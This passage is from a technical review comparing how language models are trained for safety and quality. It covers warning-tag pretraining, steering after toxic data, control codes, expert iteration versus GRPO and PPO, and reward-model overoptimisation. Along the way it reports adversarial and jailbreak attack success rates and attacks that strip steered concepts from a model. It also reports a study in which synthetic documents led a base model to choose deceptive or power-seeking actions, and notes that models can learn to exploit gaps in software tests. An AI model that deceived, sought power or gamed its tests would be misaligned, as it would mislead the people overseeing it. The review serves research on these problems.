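| The full method, including warning tags | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues found that filtering alone made the model less safe, whereas Korbak and colleagues found that it worked nearly as well as conditional training. The two groups measured different things. Korbak and colleagues mainly tested whether a model writes abuse unprompted, which a model that has never read any will seldom do. Recognising and refusing a harmful request is a different skill, and Maini and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn it without some exposure to unsafe text.

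They also found that, after the mathematics training, about 8% of harmful requests succeeded if the tags had appeared in pretraining, compared with about 30% if they had appeared only in instruction tuning. That gap probably overstates the effect of timing. The 8% matches the full method's score, so the first model was apparently also trained on the rewritten texts, refusals and moral lessons, whereas the second had standard pretraining. The drop from 20.0% to 8.4% in the table better estimates what early tags add to the other measures.

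### What a model gains from reading bad text

If exposure to bad text is useful, a developer might do well to leave it in the training data unlabelled and deal with its effects later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text from C4, plus enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the data. They trained two models on each mixture.

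Training on more 4chan text generally made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, those for the model with 25% toxic data were better at telling toxic text from harmless text. A clear representation is easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. To suppress it, the researchers used steering, shifting the activity of 30 of the model's attention heads away from toxicity during generation.

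| Pretraining data | No intervention | Weak steering | Strong steering | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 | 38.9 |
| 10% toxic | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 27.5 |

The numbers are the Perspective classifier's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts about demographic groups. With about 10% toxic data, the model started out worse and ended up much better. Beyond that share, steering helped less. The toxic data improved the results of ordinary supervised fine-tuning much less than those of steering or DPO, lowering its score only from 39.3 to 37.6.

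Strong steering made the model worse at predicting text in general, and more so for the model with toxic data. Weak steering had almost no such effect. It also beat two models given a toxicity label for each sentence in pretraining, which scored 22.0 and 19.0 on the same prompts. This is the most direct evidence here for adding feedback after pretraining, since training on unlabelled toxic text and correcting the model later worked better than labelling the text from the start.

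This result comes from small models trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, though, and it depends on the later correction. Without steering, adversarial prompts succeeded 80% of the time against models trained on clean data and 82% against those trained on 10% toxic data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference with strong steering could be chance.

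*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) reports a similar result with 6.9-billion-parameter models and a different kind of bad text. After synthetic documents about AI systems that deceive people or seek power were added to the training data, the base model chose such actions in 51% of test questions, compared with 45% without the documents. After identical fine-tuning and DPO, however, it chose them less often than the model trained without the extra documents. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for post-training to target.

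This evidence suggests that deleting all the bad text is often a mistake. Both the early and the late approach depend on keeping some of it, but they differ on whether the model should learn from the start which text is bad.

### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the methods and data of *Safety Pretraining* but varied when the safety interventions began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten texts, refusals and tags at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model was trained only on text rated safe, so a late start doesn't mean that the model had to unlearn bad behaviour.

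The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary sampling | Safest start, SafeBeam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised adversarial prompts | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam relies on the model's estimate of how likely a warning tag is, and a model that has seen the tags throughout pretraining has had the most practice at estimating this. Safe and harmful text were also easiest to tell apart in the internal activity of models that had seen the tags from the start, which fits this explanation. It is less clear why a delay helps ordinary sampling. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model may need a general grasp of language first to learn more than shallow cues about safety.

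Starting the interventions early did not obviously reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when they started at the beginning, 36.7% when they started 20% of the way through, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. Models with earlier starts were also trained on more of the safety material, so the effects of timing and quantity are again hard to separate. But quantity can't be all that mattered, because starting at the beginning wasn't best in every test.

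Tice and colleagues report more encouraging results for developers who want to wait. Their most effective intervention was to add synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in difficult situations. These documents made up about 1% of the training text and reduced the share of questions on which the base model chose the misaligned action from 45% to 9%. On questions for which they had generated no matching documents, the share fell from 40% to 6%. The advantage persisted after post-training. With the same fine-tuning, DPO and system prompt, the model trained on the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without them.

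Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last 10% of base training. A developer can therefore try different sets of documents on an existing base model without repeating all of pretraining each time. One complete run took Tice and colleagues about 20,000 hours on H100 processors. The questions only tested which of two written actions a model picks, and a model might behave differently when it has to act.

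Korbak and colleagues had found that using feedback only in the last 10% of training was far less effective than using it throughout, but their last 10% was about 300 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues' was 50 billion. The tasks also differ. A model picks up names and phone numbers from all over its training text, whereas a relatively small number of documents may determine how it expects an AI assistant to behave. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites studies from the same year in which early exposure to data made its effects more resistant to later fine-tuning, which points towards starting early.

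### Labels that a developer can revise

A developer who labels pretraining data for toxicity and later wants to control flattery has to start again. *Steerable by Design* calls this "pre-committing" and tries to avoid it by labelling almost everything. The researchers took features from the internal activity of an existing model, Gemma 3 4B, and grouped 7,208 of them into 844 units, each with a plain-language description. For every stretch of about 256 tokens, the labels record some units that are present in the text and some that are absent.

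The labels also enter the model by a separate route. In an ordinary model, a control token is part of the same stream as the text, and later text can outweigh it. The paper explains the problem with a model that has to infer the source $f$ of a text, say an encyclopedia or a forum, from the context so far:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_f p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}, f)\; p(f \mid \text{context}).$$

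Whoever writes the context controls the last factor, so a few forum-like sentences can make the model write like a forum. If the developer supplies $f$ from outside, that factor disappears. In the new design, one network processes the labels and passes the result to the network that generates the text, which passes nothing back. When nobody supplies labels, the model predicts them for the next stretch of text.

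The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, in this way. To test its control, they steered it and other models towards various concepts, used automated attacks to try to remove each concept from the answers, and had a language model judge how much of it remained. In one black-box test, Mancelle-3B kept 88% to 92% of its concept score, while two stronger open models steered by an instruction in the prompt kept 26% and 19%.

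The fairer comparison is with Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, after fine-tuning on steered conversations. It kept 85% with written instructions and 73% with SteerLM-style labels, so late training recovered most of the robustness in this test. The difference was clearer with a stronger attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which removed 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle-3B, compared with 21 of 47 and 11 of 33 from the two versions of Pythia. When an attacker could use the models' gradients to optimise the input, Mancelle-3B kept 81% and the Pythia versions kept 33% to 42%. Attacks that directly changed Mancelle-3B's internal activity weakened its control about as much as they weakened other kinds of steering.

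A smaller experiment compared two models with the same training data and similar numbers of parameters. A 412-million-parameter version with the separate channel kept concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50 out of 2 under attacks on its input, while the best result for an ordinary 399-million-parameter model was 0.83. This shows that the design works as a whole, but the two models differ in architecture as well as in when they first saw the labels. To isolate the effect of timing, someone would have to add the same channel to an already pretrained model and train the channel at that stage.

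Such detailed labels take a lot of computation to produce. Labelling took only 5% to 10% of the computation for Mancelle-3B because training went over the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. For a single pass over fresh text, the researchers estimate that labelling would need about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. Korbak and colleagues had said that scoring takes little computation compared with pretraining, which is true for a small classifier that produces a single rating. Mancelle-3B also scored lower than the fine-tuned Pythia on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (35.0% compared with 38.6%), which the researchers attribute to the repeated data.

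The labels describe content, and no person judged whether that content was good. Someone therefore still has to decide what to ask for, but the method lets them decide later.

### Untested at the scale of leading models

Apart from PaLM 2, the largest model in any of these studies has 8 billion parameters, and the study that used it tested domain names instead of judgments. The largest model used to compare early and late training has 6.9 billion. None of the experiments followed labelled pretraining with large-scale reinforcement learning, which is now a standard part of training leading models. Maini and colleagues' results suggest that the effects of early training survive a little fine-tuning on mathematics, but it is unknown whether they would survive months of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and long tasks with tools.

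The value of feedback during pretraining could rise or fall with model size. If larger models forget their training data less easily, as Korbak and colleagues argue, unwanted behaviour learned in pretraining becomes harder to remove and early labels become more useful. But larger models may also be better at recognising abusive or false text without labels, which would make labels less useful. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by placing the same number of labelled tokens early or late in the training of models of several sizes, then giving them all the same reinforcement learning.

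## How do control codes and expert iteration compare with reinforcement learning?

Expert iteration discards every failed response. Training with control codes keeps them, but the labelled text often comes from people or an older version of the model. The strongest argument for reinforcement learning is that it directly makes failed responses less likely and samples from the current model throughout training, so the feedback is about mistakes the model still makes.

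*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compares training methods by where their samples come from and how much weight each sample gets in the update. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning takes its samples from a fixed model and trains only on the correct ones. An online version does the same with samples from the current model. GRPO also samples from the current model, but it varies the weight with the reward. An experiment could change only the sample source or only the weighting, but most comparisons so far change both.

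### One prompt, eight attempts

Suppose a model answers a math problem eight times and gets it right twice. In the table, a positive weight makes a response more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

| Method | Each of the 2 right answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert iteration, keeping all correct answers | +1 | 0 |
| Conditional training | +1, after the label "good" | +1, after the label "bad" |
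| REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 | +1 | −1 |
| PPO, if its value function predicts 25% success | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

GRPO gives a correct answer more weight when correct answers to that problem are rarer. If one answer in eight is right, that answer gets a weight of 2.65. If seven are right, each gets 0.38, again totalling 2.65. Expert iteration would give the easier problem seven times as much weight as the harder one, unless the developer caps the number of answers per problem.

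Failures also help to identify bad steps inside good answers. Suppose one of the two right answers contains an invalid step that happened to do no damage, and four of the six wrong answers contain the same step. Expert iteration trains the model to reproduce the step along with the rest of the right answer. Under GRPO, the step gets $1.73 - 4 \times 0.58 = -0.58$, so the model learns to avoid it. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, derive the general rule. If $n$ of $G$ answers are right, and the step appears in $k^+$ right answers and $k^-$ wrong ones, its total weight is

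$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}\right).$$

The sign depends only on whether the step is more common in right answers than in wrong ones.

The difference from expert iteration is smaller than it looks, because filtering also discourages the invalid step, though less strongly and without using the failures. A model that imitated the two right answers perfectly would use the step half the time, down from five times in eight. When the samples come from the current model, filtering is equivalent to REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0. If rewards are only right or wrong, any advantage of reinforcement learning over filtering must therefore come from the conditions of real training, where samples are few, updates are large and some of the data are out of date.

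### A comparison with human judges

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) is the only one of these comparisons in which people both supplied the feedback and judged the results. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 demonstrations, then had it write two responses to each of 10,000 other instructions. Sixteen crowdworkers, chosen because they usually agreed with the researchers, picked the better response in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it for PPO, best-of-$n$ and a single round of expert iteration. Crowdworkers then compared each model's responses to 805 test instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

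The researchers also repeated the experiment using 13 combinations of language models and prompts as simulated judges. To imitate human inconsistency, they flipped a quarter of the simulated labels used in training. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's response over text-davinci-003's. Each figure's standard error is a little under two percentage points.

| Method | Human feedback and human judges | Simulated feedback and judges |
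| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| DPO | not tested | 46.8% |
| Best-of-1024 | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration, one round | 45.7% | 41.9% |
| Starting model | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| Imitating the preferred response in each pair | 37.9% | 36.6% |
| Quark | not tested | 35.6% |
| Binary reward conditioning | not tested | 32.4% |

PPO clearly improved on the starting model by a large margin, while expert iteration's gain of 1.4 points with human judges could easily be chance. Expert iteration also fell well short of best-of-1024, although a model that imitates the selected responses perfectly should do just as well. Dubois and colleagues conclude that it is hard to train the benefit of best-of-$n$ into a model, and that a more complex algorithm such as PPO may be worth using.

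The results for control codes are weaker evidence. The researchers dropped both methods after they did poorly in simulation, so people never judged the responses. The version of Quark they used trains only on the highest-scoring group of responses, so it tests filtering more than it tests labels. Binary reward conditioning does use labels, marking one response in each pair as preferred and the other as not, but a good response gets the bad label whenever its partner was better. The method also never samples from the improved model, a step that mattered a great deal in the original Quark experiments.

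Human judges found the model worse after it was trained to imitate the preferred responses. The sampling temperature may be part of the reason. The researchers sampled the pairs of responses at a temperature of 1.0 but tested the finished models at 0.7, which produces fewer odd word choices. The preferred response in a pair may therefore have been no better than what the starting model wrote in the test.

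Length may also explain part of PPO's success, because the crowdworkers tended to prefer longer responses. Responses averaged 278 characters for the starting model, 570 for best-of-16 and 637 for PPO. The crowdworkers even preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT, which had instructions to keep its responses under 1,000 characters. In a related automatic test without that restriction, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons with text-davinci-003 and the PPO model won 44%.

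### More optimisation helps, then hurts

Dubois and colleagues also varied how strongly each method optimized the reward model's score, by running PPO for longer or drawing more samples for best-of-$n$ and expert iteration. With human feedback, the models that raised the score most effectively won more comparisons as the score rose, up to a point, and then won fewer as it kept rising. Simulated feedback produced the same pattern only when it was as inconsistent as human feedback.

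When all the labels came from one GPT-4 prompt, the decline disappeared and best-of-1024 did far better than PPO, the reverse of the result with human labels. GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as a crowdworker's, matching the majority view of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. But they were more consistent. A further judgment from GPT-4 disagreed with the majority of three others from GPT-4 10% of the time, while the same measure for people was 35%. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which is easier to over-optimise.

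The ranking of training methods can therefore depend on how consistent the judge is. The best method for a noisy human judge may differ from the best one for an automatic checker that always gives the same output the same score.

### Expert iteration with an answer key

*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared expert iteration, PPO and control codes on school mathematics. The feedback was mainly an automatic reward for reaching the known answer, and no people judged the results. Training started from Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters that had been fine-tuned on example solutions.

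In each round of expert iteration, the researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem, removed wrong and duplicate ones, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the rest. For control codes, they labelled individual steps in solutions from the best expert-iteration model. They had that model finish each partial solution many times, and labelled a step good if at least half of the attempts reached the right answer. They then trained a model on the labelled steps and prompted it with the "good" label before each step it wrote.

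| Method | One attempt, 7B | One attempt, 13B | Best of 96 attempts, 7B | Best of 96 attempts, 13B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Good and bad step labels | 45% | 51% | 73% | 83% |
| PPO | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |

Expert iteration did best, and it needed only two rounds. When training began from the pretrained models without example solutions, PPO was one point ahead on the same benchmark, GSM8K. But on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, expert iteration reached 58% and 69%, compared with 44% and 51% for PPO. Starting from the fine-tuned models, PPO needed about 60,000 samples to reach its best accuracy on GSM8K, and expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both still took about a day, because PPO's extra memory requirements slowed down sampling. In the runs without example solutions,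 cutting expert iteration to four samples per problem reduced its total number of samples to PPO's level and lowered its accuracy by only a few points.

The step labels did not work as intended. When the model chose its own labels, it often wrote the "bad" label, followed by a valid step and a correct answer. Havrilla and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned the difference between good and bad steps. An even balance of good and bad labels also gave worse results than any mixture with more good ones. We would expect more bad examples to help if they were teaching the model something useful.

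Havrilla and colleagues suggest that PPO beat expert iteration in *AlpacaFarm* but not here because the rewards were different. An answer key is reliable, whereas a reward model has errors that a policy can exploit. PPO's clipping and KL penalty limit how far the policy can exploit them, and basic expert iteration has neither. This explanation may be right about longer training, but it doesn't fit the *AlpacaFarm* result well. One round of expert iteration there didn't even reach the quality of the best-of-$n$ responses it was imitating, which suggests that the policy improved too little rather than over-optimising the reward.

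### Training only on correct answers, with fresh samples

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested whether GRPO's use of incorrect answers explains its success. In each iteration, they used the current model to sample four answers to each of 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000. An automatic checker again supplied the feedback. RAFT trained only on the correct answers.

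They also tried RAFT++, which borrows two features from PPO. The model takes several training steps on each batch, so by the later steps it differs from the model that wrote the samples. To account for this, RAFT++ multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It also clips that ratio so that no token can change the model too much in one iteration. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

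| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Repeated rounds of DPO | Yes | 48.8% | not tested |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which adds a probability ratio and clipping to RAFT, nearly matched GRPO on both models and beat PPO and REINFORCE. On Qwen, it scored 3.8 points above plain RAFT and 0.2 below GRPO. The clipping was essential, since the method did worse than plain RAFT with the probability ratio alone.

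RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it. By then, the RAFT++ model had lost much of its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so its samples were more alike and less useful for training. Relaxing the upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results.

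GRPO's advantage over plain REINFORCE came mostly from ignoring problems where every sampled answer was wrong. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE makes all of them less likely, whereas GRPO does nothing because each answer's reward equals the group's average. Xiong and colleagues removed such problems from REINFORCE's training on Llama and saw the largest improvement of any change they tried. Removing problems with only correct answers helped little, as did dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

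### Why a later study found a large gap

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) reports a different result. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers, some filters and transformations, and a final operation such as a count or a median. A program checks the answer. Both methods trained small sets of weights added to Qwen3-4B-Base (LoRA adapters) instead of the whole network.

GRPO trained for 300 steps, with new samples at every step. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew a single batch of 192 answers to each problem from the base model and trained on the correct ones for several passes. On the easy and mixed sets, each method drew 19,200 samples. For each set of problems, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for fine-tuning but only one recipe for GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain GRPO's lead.

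| Training problems | Fine-tuning on correct answers | GRPO | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy problems | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| The 73 mixed problems that the base model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The base model scored 67.3%, so fine-tuning had barely helped. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, it scored between 40.7% and 58.0%, compared with 29.0% for the base model and at most 29.7% for fine-tuning. GRPO still did better on the test set when Chaudhry counted every GRPO answer that ran out of space as wrong and every such fine-tuning answer as right. On longer problems outside the training range, GRPO ran out of space too often for a fair comparison.

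The two studies gave their filtering methods very different conditions.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training problems | About 860,000 | At most 100 |
| Source of samples for filtering | Current model, every iteration | Base model, once |
| Task | Competition and school mathematics | Generated counting problems |
| Measure of accuracy | Average of 16 random attempts | One attempt, taking the likeliest token each time |
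| GRPO's lead over filtering | 0.2 and 0.8 points over RAFT++ | 8.4 to 10.9 points |

Fresh samples explain part of the gap. In an additional experiment on the 73 problems, Chaudhry ran three rounds of fine-tuning, drawing new samples from the latest model for the second and third. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, or about 30%. That figure is rough, because the extra rounds also added training steps and examples, and testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. Three rounds are also far fewer than GRPO's 300 refreshes, and nobody knows how much of the gap 300 rounds of fine-tuning would have closed.

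The balance between easy and hard problems probably explains more of the gap. Hard problems made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, or 7%. GRPO sampled every problem equally often and gave rare successes extra weight. Singh and colleagues had limited such an imbalance by capping the number of solutions per problem, but Chaudhry used no cap and acknowledges that one might have narrowed the gap.

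Before training, Chaudhry predicted that fine-tuning would recover most of GRPO's advantage if it used only problems with a mix of right and wrong answers, which are the ones GRPO can learn from. Instead, accuracy fell by 2.7 points. This fits with the finding by Xiong and colleagues that REINFORCE improved when problems the model never answered correctly were dropped. REINFORCE improved because it had been learning from those problems. Fine-tuning on correct answers never uses them, so dropping them can't help it.

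The way the studies measured accuracy may also make the methods look more alike. Chaudhry rewarded one model only for stating a final answer clearly, right or wrong, and its average accuracy over random attempts rose from 42.5% to 60.3%. Part of the large improvement that Xiong and colleagues saw in every method could also come from learning to finish and format an answer, which a model can learn through filtering as easily as through GRPO.

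Chaudhry writes that the results do not contradict the earlier study, because they apply to data sampled once from the base model. For a developer with few prompts, the results still show an important limitation of the form of expert iteration that takes the least compute.

### With equally fresh samples, failures still helped

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO and filtering using equally fresh samples. Their model, a small network trained from scratch, had to reduce a string of letters to a single target letter by applying replacement rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". Both methods used the same prompts, optimiser and KL penalty, and drew four samples per prompt from the current model. The automatic reward depended on the format and the final letter, but not on whether each replacement followed the rules.

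Filtering again improved faster at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. The gap was widest on the hardest problems, which the model could solve within its length limit only by combining several replacements into one. The model learned such shortcuts under both methods. After filtering, most of them were invalid, because the model had learned to copy every step of any answer that happened to end correctly. With GRPO, it increasingly used valid ones. This matches the example of the invalid step and suggests that learning from failed answers helps, even when filtering uses equally fresh samples.

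GRPO improved on the base model more here than in Chaudhry's study. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups with 1,024 attempts per problem, whereas the GRPO model solved some within 16. In the counting task, the base model already solved 98.0% of sampled test problems within 64 attempts, and GRPO only made it more likely to succeed on a single attempt. The letter task was designed so that ordinary solutions wouldn't fit, which leaves much more room for new methods. A follow-up with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits also found new shortcuts after GRPO, but it did not include filtering.

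### When failures help and when they hurt

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested whether a model can learn from its failures alone. They trained Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems with an automatic checker. One version learned only from correct answers and another only from incorrect ones.

Learning only from correct answers improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a single attempt, but with more than eight attempts per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Learning only from incorrect answers nearly matched the other methods on a single attempt. With 256 attempts, it did as well as the untrained model or better, while PPO and GRPO generally did worse than the untrained model. With Qwen3-4B, learning only from incorrect answers reached 94.0% on the MATH benchmark, about the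 same as GRPO's 93.9%, while learning only from correct answers brought no improvement.

Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Rewarding the first takes probability away from the other two, even if they also lead to correct answers. Penalising the first raises the other two in proportion to their existing probabilities. Rewards therefore narrow the model's output, while penalties preserve its alternatives. Zhu and colleagues describe penalties as refining what the model already knows. They also found that giving failures more weight than successes in REINFORCE improved results over a range of attempts.

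That seems to clash with the harm that Xiong and colleagues traced to problems where every answer was wrong. The findings may differ because the models differed in strength. If a model already gives much of its probability to correct answers, penalising a wrong one mostly shifts probability towards correct ones. The Llama model that Xiong and colleagues used began at 13.1% accuracy, so most of the probability taken from one wrong answer probably went to other wrong answers. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

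*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) states the same limitation, that a penalty specifies which outputs to avoid but not which should become more likely instead. The paper applies learning from failures to tasks where a checker can prove an answer wrong but can't prove it right. Software tests are one example, since a program can pass them all and still have an error. Rewarding every program that passes would teach the model to exploit gaps in the tests. Some human judgments are also one-sided. Finding a false claim in a summary shows that the summary is flawed, but a reader who finds none may have missed one.

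Penalties can also make training unstable. *OneReason Technical Report*, which describes a recommendation model, reduced the weight on failures to stabilise reinforcement learning, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues recommend. It also found that GRPO concentrated the model's recommendations on a few items. Fine-tuning on selected samples afterwards improved the results, most clearly when the model had to retrieve a longer list. This fine-tuning seems to have broadened the range of recommendations that reinforcement learning had narrowed, perhaps because the samples came from several specialised models instead of one.

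Developers can also combine the methods. Lambert calls rejection sampling "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in preference fine-tuning, and notes that developers can apply it after instruction tuning, after reinforcement learning on preferences, or after reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

### From answer keys to people

All these comparisons except *AlpacaFarm* relied on automatic feedback, so they show how well each algorithm uses its samples when the reward is correct and costs almost nothing. Human feedback costs more and can be wrong.

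Failure is harder to define with a reward model than with a checker. When all the answers to a problem are correct, a checker gives them the same score and GRPO doesn't update the model on them. A reward model rarely gives two responses the same score. If four good responses score 8.0, 8.2, 8.4 and 8.6, GRPO gives them weights of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, just as it would if the scores were 2, 4, 6 and 8. It then makes the two lower-scoring responses less likely, even though they are good and the differences may only be noise in the ratings. Expert iteration would imitate the highest-scoring response and ignore the other three, which is a much smaller mistake.

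Fresh samples are also less useful when they are scored using old judgments. An automatic checker can grade a new answer at once, but people can't judge thousands of new responses after every update, so PPO relies on a reward model trained on older responses. Weekly batches of new comparisons, like those for Llama 2-Chat, suit the slow rounds of expert iteration as well as they suit PPO.

The results on tasks with answer keys suggest that *AlpacaFarm* underrates expert iteration, because repeated rounds with new samples consistently did better than a single round. Llama 2-Chat improved over several such rounds before Meta added PPO, but Meta did not train a version with PPO from the start for comparison. None of these studies compared several rounds of expert iteration or Quark with well-tuned PPO or GRPO, using both human feedback and human evaluation.

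## What happens when the reward model is wrong?

Constraints, control codes and filters can all rely on scores from a learned reward model, which makes mistakes. The damage depends partly on how much a single high score can raise a response's probability, and the target distributions put an upper bound on that increase.

| Method | Most that a wrong score can multiply a response's probability by | Example |
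| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditioning on a label that a share $s$ of the texts carry | $1/s$ | 5, if the label marks the top fifth |
| One round of imitating the best of $n$ | $n$ | 16, with 16 samples |
| $k$ such rounds with the same reward model | $n^k$ | 4,096, after three rounds of 16 |
| Reward with a KL penalty | No fixed bound | Overrating by 5 points multiplies the odds by 148 at $\beta = 1$ and by 22,026 at $\beta = 0.5$ |

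A limit on harm belongs in the last row because developers usually enforce it with reinforcement learning, and it adds the cost model's errors to the reward model's. By this measure, conditional training is the safest and reinforcement learning the most exposed. But the same bounds apply to good responses, so a method that can make an overrated response at most five times as likely can do no more for an excellent one. The important comparison is how much real quality each method gains before errors start making its responses worse, which only experiments can measure.

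### Gold and proxy reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement. Having people judge responses at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against a proxy, using best-of-$n$ or PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout.

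With both methods, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, measured from its starting value, fitted two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much early optimisation helps, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that benefit. (This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty's weight.) Each method has its own coefficients, which change smoothly with the proxy's size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

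The curves imply different risks. Best-of-$n$ can lose some of its improvement, but losing all of it would take an impractical number of samples. Its curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at about 150 samples, losing the whole gain would take roughly 25 million.

The reinforcement learning curve returns to the starting quality at 2.7 times the distance $d$ at which it peaks. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. If the curve still held that far out, a developer would therefore lose all the improvement by training 2.7 times too long, which is a much easier mistake to make.

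Gao and colleagues did not test expert iteration. With perfect imitation and an unchanged reward model, it would follow the best-of-$n$ curve, with each round adding about $\log n$ to the divergence. If the curve peaked at a divergence of 4, running about 3.4 times as many rounds as it took to reach the peak would undo the gain. So repeated selection loses much of the protection that a single round gets from needing so many samples to reach a high divergence.

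### Equal distance is not equal pressure

At the same KL divergence, PPO gained less than best-of-$n$ before the peak and lost less after it. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either score. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reinforcement learning exploits a flawed reward model less.

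The methods' results looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score. PPO had the larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but its gold score reached a higher peak. These experiments therefore don't show that selection is harmed less by a bad reward model than reinforcement learning is.

They also found little benefit from the KL penalty. It raised PPO's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score, so it acted like stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

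Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the proxy score is then real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

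New comparisons can correct this second kind of error. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

Four stages would add $1.39\,\beta d$ to the final gold score. This calculation assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances can be summed, and the researchers did not test these assumptions. The result is a reason for Meta's weekly batches of comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, and it applies whichever algorithm trains the policy.

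The gold model also stands in for people, and the experiments don't account for its errors. Dubois and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in win rates when they used real human feedback in *AlpacaFarm*.

### More comparisons raise the peak slowly

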